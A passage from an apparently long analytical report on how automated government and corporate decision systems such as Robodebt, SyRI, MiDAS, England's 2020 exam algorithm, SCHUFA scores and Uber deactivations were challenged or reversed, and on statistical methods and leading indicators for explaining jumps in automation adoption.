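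Averaging gives wrong results for anyone whose income varied. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat this person as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, and the department would demand money back.

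Before the scheme, staff checked about 20,000 mismatches a year. At its peak, the automated system processed about that many each week. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a public inquiry, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. Officials and private debt collectors pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* counts more than 500,000 victims.

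Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a pilot in April 2015 and faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept it going until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). It survived partly because few challenges led to a binding decision. From 2017, members of a federal tribunal rejected debts calculated by averaging income, but the tribunal didn't publish those decisions and the government didn't appeal, so they affected only the people who had brought the cases. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, officials cancelled her debt before a judge could rule on it.

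Deanna Amato's lawsuit got further. The government conceded that it had no legal basis for the averaged debt, and the Federal Court made orders to that effect on 27 November 2019. The department had told its staff about a week earlier to stop raising debts based on averaging alone, so the lawsuit seems to have stopped the scheme before the court made those orders.

In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the debts to zero. The settlement was worth about A$1.8 billion, which "reflected the scale of the scheme, rather than the nature of the redress", according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Most of it was money the government should never have asked for. According to The Independent, a later payout brought about the largest legal settlement in Australian history.

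The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023 and called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). Averaging had ended more than three years earlier, so the inquiry can't have stopped it, though it may have made a repeat less likely.

Officials now need better evidence of what someone earned each fortnight. The agency gets some of it through more automation, by filling in people's income reports with payroll data that employers send to the tax office every payday. Community Legal Centres Australia notes that some decisions to suspend payments, which can leave people with no income, are still automated.

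### Systems that ended in the Netherlands, Michigan and England

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a Dutch tool for finding welfare and tax fraud. It linked government records on people's work, taxes, housing and benefits, and produced a "risk report" on anyone who seemed worth investigating. A person then investigated, so the software didn't decide cases itself. Officials didn't tell people individually about their risk reports, though people could ask.

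SyRI was never very large. Dutch anti-fraud teams ran 160 projects between 2008 and 2014, and 22 of them used SyRI or its precursors, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the judgment that ended the system. Officials launched only five more from 2015, after a new law gave SyRI a legal basis. DutchNews.nl reported in *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020) that four local authorities had used it.

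Civil society groups sued in March 2018, and the court ruled on 5 February 2020. It held that the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" to justify its intrusion into people's private lives, and declared that the legislation had no binding effect. The government stopped using SyRI and didn't appeal. Investigators could still look into suspected fraud without it.

Michigan's unemployment agency went further than the Dutch by also letting software decide who was guilty of fraud. MiDAS went live in October 2013, around the time the agency cut about 400 staff. When a claimant's figures didn't match an employer's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If the claimant didn't answer, the software could find them guilty of fraud. The state then demanded the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, and could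 take it from wages and tax refunds. MiDAS also spread quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, the same mistake Australia made two years later.

Michigan accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud over almost two years. When it later reviewed about 22,000 cases that its MiDAS software had decided alone, it reversed 93% of them. Claimants and a trade union sued in April 2015, and the state's unemployment agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases that summer. A settlement in early 2017 committed the state to reviewing the old cases and repaying people. The agency kept using MiDAS, with staff making the fraud decisions.

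In 2020, England withdrew exam grades set by an algorithm four days after releasing them. The government had cancelled exams because of Covid-19, so schools sent the regulator, Ofqual, a predicted grade for each student and a ranking of the students in each subject. Ofqual's algorithm used each school's results from earlier years, adjusted for the current students' past attainment, to set how many of each grade the school would get, then assigned them by rank. In groups of more than 15, the teachers' predicted grades had no effect. A brilliant student at a school that hadn't recently produced any A grades was therefore unlikely to get one.

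On 13 August 2020, Ofqual's algorithm gave about 280,000 A-level entries in England, or 39%, a lower grade than the teachers had predicted. Students protested, and many of the government's own MPs objected. On 17 August, Ofqual and the government let students keep the algorithm's grade or the teachers' grade, whichever was higher. Lawyers had threatened to sue, but no court had ruled. The share of A and A* grades rose to about 38%, from about 25% the year before. Exams returned in 2022.

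| System | People or cases affected | What ended the automated step | Time in use | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | About 433,000 people | Government conceded during a lawsuit | 4 years 7 months | Officials need evidence of fortnightly income |
| SyRI, Netherlands | People in target areas of four municipalities | Court ruling | About 6 years under its own law | Investigations without SyRI risk reports |
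| MiDAS, Michigan | About 40,000 people | Agency gave way during a lawsuit, then settled | 22 months | Staff decide fraud cases |
| Exam grades, England | About 280,000 lowered A-level grades | Political pressure | 4 days | Teachers' grades, then exams |

Only SyRI, which was small and made no final decisions, ended with a contested ruling. In Australia and Michigan, the agencies gave way while lawsuits were pending. They may have expected to lose, but bad publicity and outside pressure could also have contributed. The timing doesn't show how much each mattered.

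How visible the errors were at one time seems to explain the speed of reversal better than how many people they affected. English students all got their grades on the same morning and could compare them with what their teachers expected. Australians got their debt letters one at a time over several years, about events they might barely remember, and many must have assumed the government was right. Robodebt's critics got little political help for three years.

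### Europe's rule against decisions by software alone

Private firms in the EU face a general restriction that applies before anything goes wrong. Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on solely automated decisions, applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. A company can still automate such a decision in three situations, as Rijo explains:

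- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it.
- The person has given explicit consent.

When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, the company must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

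A firm whose automated decisions don't qualify for an exception can comply in several ways. It can withdraw the system, which reverses automation. It can have a person make the final decision, which reduces automation only if that person sometimes disagrees with the system. Or it can rewrite its contracts and privacy notices so that the same process qualifies, which doesn't change who decides but might help someone contest a decision.

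### Credit scores after the SCHUFA ruling

In 2023 the EU's top court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The ruling looked important because of the size of SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, which says it has information on 68 million people, according to Aussiedlerbote's *What does the ruling on the Schufa score mean for consumers*. Banks, energy suppliers and mobile phone companies all use its scores.

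The SCHUFA ruling changed little at first. In *SCHUFA-Score*, Bergmann (2026) attributes this to an exception in Germany's own data protection law. SCHUFA also said most of its customers considered the score important but not decisive on its own. If so, a bank could continue as before, and the ruling mainly gave it a reason to describe the score as one factor among several.

German courts then disagreed about what people could demand. A court in Bayreuth ordered a credit bureau to pay a consumer €3,000 in damages (LG Bayreuth, 2025). Munich's appeal court said it intended to reject another claim, because the GDPR calls for weighing the interests in each case, not for a general ban on scoring (OLG München, 2025). According to slides by Blasek (2025), consumers could meanwhile find out their scores from credit bureaus and roughly what statistical method produced them, but not which pieces of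 information counted or by how much.

On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided four cases in which consumers had asked SCHUFA to explain their scores. SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases went back to the appeal court in Dresden because it hadn't properly checked whether the scores had led to any significant decision. But the reasoning helps future claimants. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), if a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and weighed the types against each other, and it can't refuse just by calling its method a business secret.

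The court also made the link between a score and a refusal easier to prove. If SCHUFA sent a company a consumer's score and the company turned the consumer down soon afterwards, courts will presume that the score was decisive. Before this, the consumer might have needed evidence of what happened inside the company. How detailed the explanation must be is still undecided.

In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a score based on twelve published criteria, such as payment problems and the age of the person's oldest bank contract. It plans to phase out its old scores by the end of 2028. The German court's decision came seven months after the new score, so it can't have caused the change, but the 2023 ruling and years of criticism may have. The new score makes the automated process easier to understand but no less automated.

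SCHUFA (2026) reported that the group's revenue rose 5% to €304 million in 2025. This is only rough evidence about credit scoring, because compliance and fraud prevention grew fastest. But revenue would probably have suffered if lenders had abandoned scores after 2023.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for letting software suspend or remove drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, but the case began in France, where a human rights group complained to the regulator in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority objected to temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and to temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. It found that no human had taken part in these decisions, and that drivers lost their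 income from Uber as a result.

Uber disputes this. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that fraud suspensions were usually brief, as Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also called the fine disproportionate, because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers a single year and excludes fraud suspensions, so it isn't a count of everyone the software affected over the whole period.

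The regulator says that Uber has since stopped the conduct, and Uber says that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute a suspension. By the regulator's account, Uber added people to the process years before the fine, perhaps because of the complaint or the investigation, or for its own reasons.

Whether human review reverses automation depends on what the reviewer does. In a separate case in 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human involvement in deactivating several drivers was little more than symbolic. The Dutch authority has since proposed, in draft guidance, that reviewers must have real power to overrule the software and must use it when warranted. Neither Uber nor the authority seems to have published how often reviewers now overturn a proposed deactivation, so we can't tell whether the review is a real reversal or a formality.

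The €825 million fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, compared with a legal maximum of 4%. Uber has appealed. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites an analysis finding that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled or was under challenge. Other companies therefore have reason to doubt that the full fine will stand, though a fine of this size could still persuade them to add reviewers.

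### Britain loosens its rule

Legal limits on automation can also be temporary. Britain kept a version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it on 5 February 2026. British firms may now let software make significant decisions about people without qualifying for one of the old exceptions, as long as they provide safeguards, including a way to contest the outcome. The stricter rule remains for sensitive data.

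The European Commission proposed a similar change in November 2025. Its text would turn Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. It would also clarify that a company can leave a decision to software even if a human could have made it. PPC Land notes that the Uber case would have looked different under that text.

The British change is too recent to show up in adoption figures. It may not have a large effect, because the law already allowed many automated decisions under a contract or with consent, and legal permission alone did little to spread automated document review. Most likely, firms will drop reviewers who almost always agreed with the software, which would change how the law describes the process more than it changes the decisions.

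### Is it harder to go back?

Some legal scholars worry that automation is difficult to undo because of what they call technological-legal lock-in. The argument, first made about judges who work with AI advisers, runs roughly as follows:

1. An institution turns its rules and procedures into software. Changing a rule now also means changing code, contracts and budgets, and some people will have an interest in keeping the system as it is.
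2. Staff lose practice at making the decisions themselves and come to trust the software too much. They may eventually see its limits as the natural way of doing things.
3. The rule is harder to see than a statute or a published judgment, so fewer people challenge it.
4. The software keeps applying patterns from old data while social attitudes change, unless someone pays to update it.

Lock-in differs from hysteresis in the adoption model, where institutions keep a system partly because others use it. Lock-in could keep an agency from reversing automation even if no other institution copied that agency.

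The four public cases fit part of this argument and contradict the rest. None of the agencies was too dependent on its software to go back, and stopping was easy once the people in charge decided to. In England, Ofqual dropped its algorithm in four days, though it had taken about five months to prepare, and teachers had already submitted grades that could replace the algorithm's. Australia's department ended averaging by instructing its staff to stop. Michigan put people back in charge of fraud decisions even though it had cut staff.

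The delay came before the decision to stop, which fits the claim about visibility much better. People can't contest a decision if they don't know how it came about. Michigan's claimants often didn't know they had been accused until the state took their money, and people with SyRI risk reports usually had no reason to ask about them. In survey research by the Dutch authority, nearly two in five residents were unaware that they can ask for a person to step in when software makes a decision about them.

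However, these cases are famous because the systems failed and ended. An agency whose software makes smaller mistakes, or makes them about people who never complain, won't appear on any list of reversals. The private cases help correct this bias because they include systems that survived, usually with more explanation or review. Thousands of companies have built SCHUFA's score into their own procedures, so abandoning it would be far harder than switching off a scheme that a single department runs.

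A system can also end and come back. SyRI succeeded Waterproof, a project Dutch officials launched in 2005 that compared the water use of people on benefits in 65 municipalities with their stated living arrangements. After the data protection authority criticised how it linked records, officials moved that work into a protected environment they called the "black box", which ran until 2010. Parliament then gave the method a legal basis as SyRI from 2014, so record-linking continued under a new name and with changed safeguards.

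The same thing seems to have happened after the 2020 ruling. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports found in 2022 that Dutch authorities had kept using a slightly adapted version of SyRI in some poor neighbourhoods. In 2024 parliament passed a law that opponents call "Super SyRI", which covers data-sharing partnerships between public bodies and sometimes private ones.

Optimists think courts are good at fixing automation because they can judge a particular system after seeing what it does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) defends adapting existing law case by case, against those who want legislators to prepare for technology in advance. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, said the SyRI decision set "a strong legal precedent for other courts to follow", according to Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020).

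The Dutch court rejected the SyRI law as written, mainly because outsiders couldn't check how the system worked, but it didn't ban linking records to find fraud. A successor that people can inspect and challenge would fix that problem, but repeating the hidden scoring under a new law would evade the ruling. The version that Lighthouse Reports describes looks closer to evasion, since officials had kept it quiet. The 2024 law at least went through parliament, and opponents can challenge it in court as they did SyRI.

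The optimistic view is weakest on timing. Robodebt's legal flaw was simple, and tribunal members had identified it by 2017, but the government kept raising debts for more than two years because no one had obtained a binding court ruling. It could end any individual case by cancelling that person's debt, which cost far less than losing the scheme. Courts correct automated errors most reliably when someone sues on behalf of many people and refuses a settlement that resolves only their own case.

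## Did the shocks cause the jumps?

Michigan's unemployment agency and Australia's welfare department both backed down during lawsuits, but the lawsuits may not have been the reason. Likewise, the shocks may not have caused the rises in automation. A shock caused a jump only if use would have grown less without it. Nobody can observe how much it would have grown, so researchers have to estimate that from the institutions' own past or from other institutions that the shock missed or hadn't yet reached.

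### A break in the trend

The log-odds test relies on the institutions' own past, so it needs only one series of figures, which is often all there is.

A break in the line shows that something changed around a date, but not what. The refinancing boom of 1998 and Fannie Mae's switch to statistical underwriting rules came within about a year of each other, and annual figures can't separate their effects. Institutions may also act before a rule takes effect because they know it is coming, which distorts the trend used to estimate what would have happened without the rule.

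Researchers can also easily pick the date after seeing the figures. Someone who tests each of ten years for a break, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 40% chance of finding at least one break by chance alone. Courts, regulators and software companies do something nearly every year, so there will usually be a nearby event that seems to explain the break. Monthly figures and a date fixed in advance reduce this problem. The Frankfurt exchange's fee cut of January 1998 is less open to it, because the exchange's share of Bund trading had barely moved for a year and then jumped in the month of the cut.

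### Hazard models with changing conditions

A hazard model, like the one used on small-business scoring, can include changing conditions such as the price of software, the number of earlier adopters, or whether an institution's state has passed a law. Suppose 10% of the lenders that haven't yet adopted do so each year in states without a law, and 20% in states with one. If the lenders are otherwise alike, the law doubles the hazard rate. But if a ruling takes effect everywhere on the same day, there are no unaffected lenders to compare with, and the model can't separate the ruling's effect from that of anything else that was new that month.

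An estimate of what caused adoption can be wrong if the researcher leaves out another cause, especially one that grows over time as adoption does. In the 1950s, the sociologists Coleman, Katz and Menzel studied how 125 doctors in four small Illinois cities began prescribing tetracycline, a new antibiotic. Their book became a standard example of people adopting something because their colleagues had. *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001) added data on drug advertising to a hazard model of the same doctors, and the effect of colleagues disappeared. Lederle, which launched the drug, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the country in the drug's first year, about two a week. When asked what had influenced them most, 38% of the doctors named sales representatives and 20% named colleagues.

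That conclusion is disputed. When the analysis accounts for conditions that all the doctors in a city shared at the same time, their network does seem to matter. Researchers have studied the same 125 doctors for decades and still disagree about whether there was a cascade.

The same problem could easily arise with software, because vendors advertise heavily after a favourable ruling. With a model that omits advertising, researchers might attribute adoptions to the ruling or to imitation when marketing caused them. The small-business scoring study measured neither advertising nor how many other banks had adopted, so its results can't separate the effects of imitation and marketing.

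### Staggered rollouts

The most convincing of the methods compares institutions that a change has already reached with those it has not yet reached, as researchers did with autoquote at the NYSE. But this comparison can go wrong in at least three ways.

When a change is phased in, somebody usually chooses who gets it first. Hendershott and colleagues report that the exchange started autoquote with large, active stocks and with specialists who were receptive to new technology. Those stocks might have attracted algorithms faster even without autoquote.

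States that permit a system early can also be a poor comparison for states that permit it later. Suppose that 10% of lenders use a system in each of two states. State A permits it fully in 2021 and State B in 2023, and in both states permission raises the share by 10 points a year from then on. In 2023 the share rises from 10% to 20% in B and from 30% to 40% in A. Because the rise is the same in both, using A as the comparison for B would wrongly suggest that permission had no effect.

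The standard regression for such data makes comparisons of this kind automatically. *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) credits Goodman-Bacon (2021) with showing that, where effects differ, the regression can even give some effects negative weight, so that a real rise in one place lowers the estimated average. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026), a study of AI's demand for electricity, uses a common remedy, comparing each newly affected region only with regions that haven't been affected yet. This remedy can't be used once every region has been affected.

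The third problem matters most for cascades. If adoption by one institution pushes others to adopt, some of those still waiting will switch early. Adoption then rises in the comparison group too, and the difference between the groups shrinks. A study of a staggered rollout is therefore likely to underestimate jumps caused by institutions influencing each other.

### The events side by side

The table lists the main dated events in the four histories, with the change in use over at most about three years.

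| Event | Type | Change in use | Evidence that the event mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B defines sound credit scoring, 1970s | Permission | Unmeasured for consumer credit; almost none for mortgages and small-business loans | Fair evidence that permission wasn't enough |
| *Da Silva Moore*, 2012 | Permission | No surge, but no consistent figures | Weak |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release underwriting software, 1995 | Gatekeeper's rule | From nothing to 22% and 36% of their loans in 1998 | Fair, with no comparison group |
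| Fair Isaac's pooled small-business model, 1995 | Cost shock | 9% to 58% of large banks, end of 1994 to mid-1997 | Weak, since the existing trend pointed to about 55% |
| Refinancing boom, 1998 | Workload shock | 9% to 56% of Fannie Mae's loans, 1997 to 2000 | Weak, with one earlier year and new software rules |
| Frankfurt's fee cut on Bund futures, 1998 | Cost shock | 40% to 97% of trading in seven months | Good on timing, though easier access also helped |
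| Domain-name policy, December 1999 | Mandate, through contracts | 1 case to about 1,850 in a year | Strong, but people decide the cases |
| Autoquote at the NYSE, 2003 | Gatekeeper's rule | Messages up about 50% in the most active stocks within months | Good on direction, but the size matches a normal year's growth |
| Regulation NMS, 2005 | Mandate, in effect | NYSE's share of its own stocks fell from 79% to 31%, January 2005 to June 2008 | Fair, as the NYSE was already planning to automate |
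| NYSE Hybrid Market, 2006–07 | Gatekeeper's rule | Floor's share fell from 15% to 11% in about two months | Good, with stocks switching in stages |
| Collin County's online platform, 2019 | Mandate without a penalty | Both sides used it in under 4% of cases in a year | Good evidence that an order alone wasn't enough |

Permission alone did little in these cases. The large changes came where someone could make others switch, or where switching became cheaper for many traders at once. In Collin County, however, the court ordered people to use the platform and almost nobody did.

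The best-designed comparisons also found the smallest effects. Hybrid raised the log-odds of electronic trading by 0.36, while the log-odds of Fannie Mae's share rose by about 2.6 in the three years after 1997. Shocks may do less than they appear to, and careful methods may remove the exaggeration. But a comparison made during a rollout of a few months misses later effects, as well as any that spread to the stocks still waiting. So the table doesn't show whether the large changes had their triggers as the main cause. The Bund is the only case with both a very large change and a sharp break at a known date.

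### Cases where nothing happened

People remember an event because something followed it. Suppose courts approve a new kind of software in 200 markets and never consider it in 200 similar ones, and its use jumps within three years in 20 markets of each group. The rulings had no effect, but someone who collects jumps that followed rulings will find 20 cases that seem to show they did.

To test whether the shocks caused the jumps, we would have to count the rulings that were followed by no change, and the jumps and slow climbs that had no ruling before them. The four histories do include some failures. Regulation ATS hardly moved NYSE-listed shares off the floor, and online traders ignored the EU's complaints platform. But these failures are on record mostly because somebody had expected them to succeed, and people rarely write about minor rule changes that were never supposed to matter. We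 therefore can't use the share of events in the table that preceded a jump to estimate how often shocks cause jumps.

A better design starts with a full list of places, including those where nothing happened. Two studies from outside the four fields do this.

### Civil service in American cities

In the late nineteenth century, American politicians commonly gave city jobs to their supporters. Civil service reform replaced this practice with hiring by examination and protected employees from being fired for political reasons. The reform did not involve computers, but it replaced officials' discretion with a formal procedure. Some states required cities to adopt it, while others let them choose.

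In *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations* (1983), the sociologists Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker compared the spread of civil service reform in states that required their cities to adopt it and states that didn't, using 167 cities between 1880 and 1935. In New York, Massachusetts and Ohio, which required it, reform spread quickly and came to each city directly from the state. In the other states it spread gradually. The first cities to adopt it there tended to be larger and to have fewer manufacturing workers and illiterate residents, but these characteristics later stopped helping to predict which cities would adopt.

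Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the early cities adopted reform because it solved a problem they had, and the later ones because it had become what a proper city did. DiMaggio and Powell described this kind of copying for legitimacy in the same year. But city characteristics could also have predicted later adoption less well because the cities with the most reason to adopt had already done so, and those still undecided were more alike.

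Choosing different characteristics also gives a different answer. *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?* analysed when 252 cities adopted merit systems between 1900 and 1940. It found that when and where reform happened depended largely on politics, including whether a city controlled its own charter, whether its state had a merit system, how long officials' terms were, and whether voters elected the council citywide. If Tolbert and Zucker's model left out political conditions like these, then, as with tetracycline, late adopters could have looked like imitators when they were waiting for local politics to change.

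The finding about the mandate is stronger because it doesn't depend on explaining the free cities, but it still rests on only three states, no matter how many cities they contained. New York and Massachusetts acted soon after Congress introduced civil service for some federal jobs in 1883, so reformers were probably already strong there. Some of their cities might have adopted civil service early without a mandate.

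### Ninety years of telephone operators

The telephone exchange shows the opposite pattern, a large change in automation with no obvious trigger. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) explains why AT&T took so long to replace its operators. The company was the largest employer in the United States, made its own equipment and had plenty of capital, so the usual explanations for slow adoption don't apply.

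Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T tested machines in the early 1900s and found they saved little and worked no better than operators. In 1917 it began advising its local companies to install them in large cities, and the first AT&T dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. The machines handled 32% of the system by 1930 and 60% by 1940, a rise in log-odds of about 0.12 a year. The last AT&T exchange to convert was on Santa Catalina Island, California, in 1978, thirteen years before the last hand-operated board in the country closed.

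To find out which places went first, Feigenbaum and Gross searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages for announcements of the change to dialling, and matched them to census records for 2,992 cities. Only 332 of those cities had switched any exchange by the 1940 census, so most of the sample consists of places where nothing had happened yet. Size explained most of the order:

| City's rank by population in 1910 | Share with at least some automatic switching by 1940 |
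|---|---|
| 1–50 | 98% |
| 51–100 | 79% |
| 101–500 | 31% |
| All others | 7% |

The reason is that possible connections grow much faster than customers. A town with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible pairs of callers, and operators needed more time and skill to connect calls as subscribers were added. The machine therefore saved a great deal in a big city but very little in a village. This is the probit model with city size in place of farm size, and adoption rose as the equipment improved and the cities grew.

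AT&T's engineers had also complained of a shortage of suitable operators, which sounds like a cost shock. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that cities where more young women already had jobs switched earlier, which weakens this explanation. But a national shortage would have affected every city at once, so it wouldn't show up in a comparison between cities. It could still have influenced the company's decision to start in 1919.

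City size doesn't explain the first thirty years, when even the largest cities waited to automate. Feigenbaum and Gross point to how closely operators' work was tied to the rest of the telephone system. Operators timed calls for billing, helped confused callers and worked with exchange names that nobody could dial. To replace them, AT&T had to redesign bills, directories, telephones and numbers. One of the most important steps was printing letters on the dial so that callers could dial the first letters of an exchange's name.

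Their model shows why a firm in this position might do nothing for a long time. Suppose each activity costs 85 cents when people do everything. If the firm automates only the central task, it saves some labour, but the machine fits badly with the manual work around it and the cost rises to 90 cents. If it automates everything, the cost falls to 65 cents, but the firm has to pay for all the new equipment at once. The firm will keep using people until full automation is worth the price, and then automate all the tasks together.

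Towns of up to 100,000 people typically had a single exchange, and the company switched everyone on it at once. The change was therefore abrupt within each such town, but the national curve was smooth because towns switched on different dates. Individual law firms or banks may instead change gradually, but a smooth rise in a survey's total is little evidence of how abruptly any one firm changed.

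The delay was not peculiar to AT&T, a regulated monopoly with no competitor to push it to automate faster. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia opened its first in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1991. State-owned postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so the comparison rules out American regulation as the main cause of the delay, but not the lack of competition.

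### Does the law follow practice?

Lawmakers often respond to changes that are already happening. Firms that use a new method lobby for legal protection, so a law may pass when use is already rising, and people may then credit it with the rest of the increase.

There is good evidence that political interests affect when laws change. In *What Drives Deregulation?*, Kroszner and Strahan used a hazard model to study when American states lifted their limits on bank branches, over about a quarter of a century. Large banks and small firms that depended on bank loans stood to gain, while small banks and rival insurance firms stood to lose. The relative strength of these groups helped explain when states deregulated, and states with more small banks did so later. Comparing states that had passed such a law with states that had not is therefore partly a comparison of places where its supporters were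 strong with places where they were weak.

The law may still have had an effect. Opponents who can delay a law can also hold back the practice, and use may then jump when they lose. If the law ratifies what people already do, use should be rising freely before it and continue at the same pace afterwards. If the law removes a barrier, use should be low or growing slowly before it and rise sharply afterwards.

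Regulation ATS, the Texas rule on remote hearings and the NYSE's Hybrid Market fit the first pattern, because each followed changes already under way.

Regulation NMS looks more like the removal of a barrier, because trading changed faster in the stocks the earlier rule had protected than in others.

Three cases fit poorly with the idea that law follows practice. In domain-name disputes, there was no established practice of this kind to ratify before ICANN wrote the policy into every contract. British Columbia's tribunal gained each new type of dispute when legislators assigned it. The timing of VantageScore's rise followed gatekeepers' decisions rather than lenders' own habits.

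If a law causes adoption, it should have the most effect on the institutions least likely to adopt by themselves, whereas a law that only ratifies existing practice should leave them as far behind as before. Tolbert and Zucker's evidence on cities under state mandates somewhat favours the law causing adoption, since the state required those cities to reform regardless of their own reasons for wanting it.

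Document review fits neither reading, because automated review was uncommon before Judge Peck approved it in *Da Silva Moore*, and the ruling doesn't seem to have increased its use much.

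## Which signs came before the past jumps?

A sign can be useful for forecasting even if it doesn't cause anything, so Regulation NMS could be a useful sign whether it made the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) lose its trading or just arrived at the same time. Its usefulness depends mainly on whether someone reading the documents of 2005 could have seen the change coming, and on how often similar documents pointed to changes that never happened.

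### Eight signs to look for

| Leading indicator | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Cost of an automated decision against a human one | Price per decision, including installation, training and checking |
| Backlog or staff shortage | Cases waiting, days to a decision, unfilled jobs |
| Systems bought but little used | Share of institutions that own the system, compared with the share of decisions that go through it |
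| A gatekeeper's pilot or announced standard | Notices from the dominant buyer, exchange, regulator or platform |
| Rules adopted with a future start date | Official registers, which give the date each rule takes effect |
| Appeals and test cases on a court's calendar | Court dockets and hearing dates |
| Shared data and formats | Whether an institution can send the same file to every system |
| Terms on which insurers and professional bodies accept the method | Policy exclusions, guidance and ethics opinions |

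American Banker's *Underwriting Software Turning Small Lenders Into Bigger Competitors* reports that Freddie Mac claimed its software, Loan Prospector, saved $300 to $650 a loan, but several lenders said they weren't saving anything. The lenders' accounts are the better guide, since they decided whether to use the software.

The gap between owning a system and using it shows how much could change quickly, because the system is already bought and installed. In the same article, 700 lenders were using Loan Prospector for more than 1,000 mortgages a week, or about one and a half each per week if the total was close to 1,000. But a gap like this can last for years, so it is a poor guide to timing. A rule with a start date gives the timing but not the size of the effect.

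Court calendars give rough dates and no outcomes, and an appeal can undo the first result, as it did for British Columbia's online tribunal.

We can test these signs by taking five past dates, looking at what a forecaster could have known at each one, and checking whether use rose sharply in the next three years. This is an easier standard to meet than a break in the log-odds, which most of these cases lack the data to show. We already know what happened after each date, so some hindsight is unavoidable.

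### Mortgage lending in 1997

The best evidence available to a forecaster at the start of 1997 was Mortech 96, a 1996 survey of mortgage lenders. American Banker's *Investment in Technology Sees Slowdown As Lenders Act to Standardize* reports that a quarter of the lenders had automated underwriting and another 27.4% had budgeted for it or planned to install it, for a total of about 52%. By the end of 1997, 54% of lenders that closed loans in their own name had automated underwriting. The two figures are close partly by luck, since they may cover different kinds of lender and some plans must have fallen through.

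The same survey also contained discouraging signs. Only 22.8% of lenders considered technology strategic to their business, and the most common aim for the next two years was to standardise existing systems. The article reported "clear signs of a slowdown in technology expansion". A forecast based on lenders' general attitude to technology, rather than their plans for this one product, would probably have been wrong.

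Staff resistance also made the software look less promising than it was. American Banker's *Automated Underwriting Makes it Possible to Increase Origination Volume*, written in 1997, reports that underwriters at CFX Mortgage in New Hampshire insisted for the first few months on reading the paper files of loans the software had already approved. Underwriters at GMAC Mortgage took two months to accept the software's decisions, yet within about a year of installing Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter, GMAC was running nearly 80% of its loans through it. The writer was a consultant who advised lenders on technology, so these were probably success stories, but they show how quickly one lender's use of the software could deepen.

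Economists expected automated underwriting to save money, but not for everyone. Feldman (1996), in *AU, Borrowing Costs and the Profitability of Mortgage Origination*, thought automated review could be cheaper in the long run, but warned that applicants who still needed a human reviewer might pay more. Passmore and Sparks (1997), in *The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization*, argued that the software would mainly cut the cost of handling low-risk borrowers. Fannie Mae was more ambitious, aiming to cut $1,000 from the cost of making a mortgage and shorten the process from eight weeks to five days, according to McDonald, Pepe and colleagues (1997) in *Desktop Underwriter*. The early users that Johnson and Tzur-Ilan studied had saved three or four days.

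Nobody could have known that interest rates would fall in 1998 and set off a refinancing boom. A forecaster could at most have said that use would rise quickly if rates fell and lenders already had the software. Pafenberg lists the boom of 2001–2003 among the reasons lenders were slow to move their business onto the internet, because staff handling a rush of applications have no time to install anything new. A backlog is therefore a good sign of a coming jump only where the system is already in place, as it was at many lenders in 1998.

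### Stock trading in 2005

The signs were much clearer in documents from 2004 and 2005. The NYSE had applied to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for permission to automate most of its trading. Financial Planning's *NYSE Moves Toward Electronic Trading* quotes its chief executive, John Thain, promising automatic execution without limits on the size or frequency of orders. The exchange's existing automatic service handled a little more than 10% of its daily volume, according to Mondo Visione, a financial markets news site. The exchange's limits restricted use of that service, so removing them was likely to increase it.

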